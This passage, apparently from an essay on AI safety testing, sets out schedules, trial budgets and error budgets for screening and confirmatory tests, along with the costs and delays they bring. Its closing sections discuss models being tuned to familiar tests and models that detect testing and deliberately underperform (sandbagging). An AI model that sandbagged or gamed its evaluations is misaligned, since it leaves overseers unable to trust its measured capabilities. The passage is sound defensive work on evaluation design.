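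Events should be the main trigger for testing, with scheduled tests as a backstop. Training should be one of those events, because a model can do damage inside a company before it is released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Incidents at other companies should also trigger tests, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one.

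### A combined design

Vaccine monitors handle false alarms by treating a signal as a reason to investigate, and the same approach works for dangerous capability tests. OpenAI followed it in 2026 with its model Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. The company had started strengthening its safeguards before reaching that conclusion.

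The following plan applies this to the example budget of 12,000 trials. The developer tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and wants to catch a rise to 1 in 1,000.

| Test | When | Size | What leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every month, and after new training, new tools or an incident | 500 trials | Any failure leads to a confirmatory test |
| Confirmatory test | After an alarm, and before each major release | 10,000 trials on fresh items | Four or more failures mean a fail |
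| Capability measurement | Every month or quarter | Depends on the tasks | A score above the warning threshold means stronger safeguards |

A system at the tolerated rate sets off a monthly screen about 5% of the time, or 0.6 times a year. The screens and the confirmatory tests they trigger therefore use about 11,900 trials a year on average, very close to the original budget. The confirmatory test wrongly fails such a system 1.9% of the time, so routine monitoring leads to a false fail in about 1% of years, compared with 70% when a single failure was enough to fail the audit. If the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the average delay before a confirmed fail is 2.1 months plus the time it takes to run the second test, compared with 1.1 months for the simple monthly audit. The extra month seems acceptable, because people are more likely to keep taking alarms seriously when few of them are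 false.

The yearly cost varies around this average. In a year with two alarms, the developer would need 26,000 trials, so it has to have money for confirmatory tests available before the alarms occur. Extra screens after new training or an incident also add to the 12,000, as do tests before major releases.

Some results, such as one verified recipe for a weapon, should lead to action before anyone confirms how often they occur. The confirmatory test is for failures whose frequency matters, such as a safeguard that occasionally lets a harmful request through.

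The developer should also fix an annual error budget before the year begins, much as vaccine monitors do with alpha spending, but here the budget limits false passes. Suppose the developer expects up to four confirmatory tests, including those before major releases, and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them passes a system that fails 1 time in 1,000. If each test allows up to three failures in 10,000 trials, its chance of a false pass is 1.0%, and the total for four tests is about 4%. If a fifth test became necessary, allowing only two failures in that test would add 0.3% and keep the total within the budget.

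When a developer divides the allowed chance of error among repeated tests, the number of trials each test needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. In a single test that tolerates no failures, showing at 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1 time in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials. Dividing the 5% chance of error among four such tests raises the requirement to 4,380 trials each, and dividing it among 20 raises it to 5,989. A developer who tests 20 releases instead of four therefore needs about a third more trials for each release.

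The developer should publish the test schedule in advance and then publish every result, including those from tests it abandoned or repeated. If the schedule lists twelve monthly screens and only eleven results appear, outsiders will notice that one is missing. The developer should also keep the same reference model for comparisons and run new trials on any system it repairs.

### Cost and delay

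A company that trains frontier models can easily afford 12,000 trials a year for failures that a short prompt can reveal and software can score. Cost is a much stronger objection to realistic tests of dangerous capabilities. If each trial took an expert one working day to run and score, 12,000 trials would occupy 50 experts for a year, and few organizations could find 50 suitable virologists.

Developers can reserve thorough tests for models that score high on simpler ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this, giving the example of a simple multiple-choice test that comes before a more thorough one. But the whole procedure can be no more sensitive than its first stage. If the multiple-choice test misses one dangerous model in five, those models never reach the thorough test. The score that triggers the thorough test should therefore be set low. Developers should also occasionally run the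 thorough test on models that scored below that threshold, which is the purpose of OpenAI's periodic deeper studies.

Testing also accounts for only part of the resources that safety work requires. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power. A company that accepts this increase for monitoring can hardly argue that a few thousand extra test prompts a month would take too much. Monitoring and testing are partly substitutes, since monitoring covers real use and may catch failures that no test set contains.

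Delay is a more serious objection, because competitors may not wait. Anthropic's current policy says that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. The confirmatory tests in the plan add little delay. If the developer restricted access after every alarm and each confirmatory test took a week, an acceptable system would be restricted for about four days a year on average. Realistic tests with human participants could take months, which is a reason to begin them well before a planned release.

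Building safeguards tends to take longer than finding out that a model needs them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November 2026 to develop new protections, and that its chief executive was prepared to extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory. Earlier warnings can shorten such delays by giving the developer more time to prepare. The example with tests every six months allowed two months for the response. A developer who expects to need four months would have to lower the warning threshold from 5 hours to 3.5.

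Testing more often can also make each test less accurate. In 2024, Anthropic found that a three-month deadline led to rushed evaluations and less work on better methods. Rushed tests tend to understate what a model can do, which raises the measurement error in the formula for the warning threshold. If quarterly tests understated ability by a factor of four and six-monthly tests by a factor of two, the quarterly schedule would need a threshold of 4.2 hours and the six-monthly one 5.0 hours, so testing more often would gain nothing. Separating screening from thorough evaluation avoids most of this problem. Screens can be frequent because they are small and automatic, and the teams that design thorough evaluations can work to a slower timetable.

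### Tuning to known tests

A published schedule of familiar tests also makes it easier for a developer to train a model to pass them. This can happen without the developer intending to cheat, as with reused test sets for medical software. The results then appear to improve while the tests become less likely to detect dangerous capabilities.

New items are the best protection, and comparing results on new and old items can reveal the problem. Suppose a model fails on none of 1,000 old items and on 8 of 1,000 equally difficult new ones. If the true failure rates were the same, all eight failures would fall among the new items only 1 time in 256. An auditor who sees such a gap should estimate the failure rate from the new items alone.

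New test items are expensive when only specialists can write them. An outside body could keep a larger stock of them and tell the developer only whether the model passed. The developer could still use older items for routine screening, as long as the confirmatory tests do not depend on them.

The timing of a test can be unpredictable even if its frequency is public. An outside auditor could test on a random day each month instead of always on the first. This would increase the average delay in the 1,000-trial monthly example by less than two days. The developer could no longer prepare a special version for the day of the test, so it would have to keep the system acceptable all month.

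Fresh test items and surprise dates don't help if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls this sandbagging and suggests either testing in a way that overcomes it or using a conservative upper bound on the model's true abilities. That bound has to be based on something other than the test scores, such as the abilities of earlier models or the amount of training.
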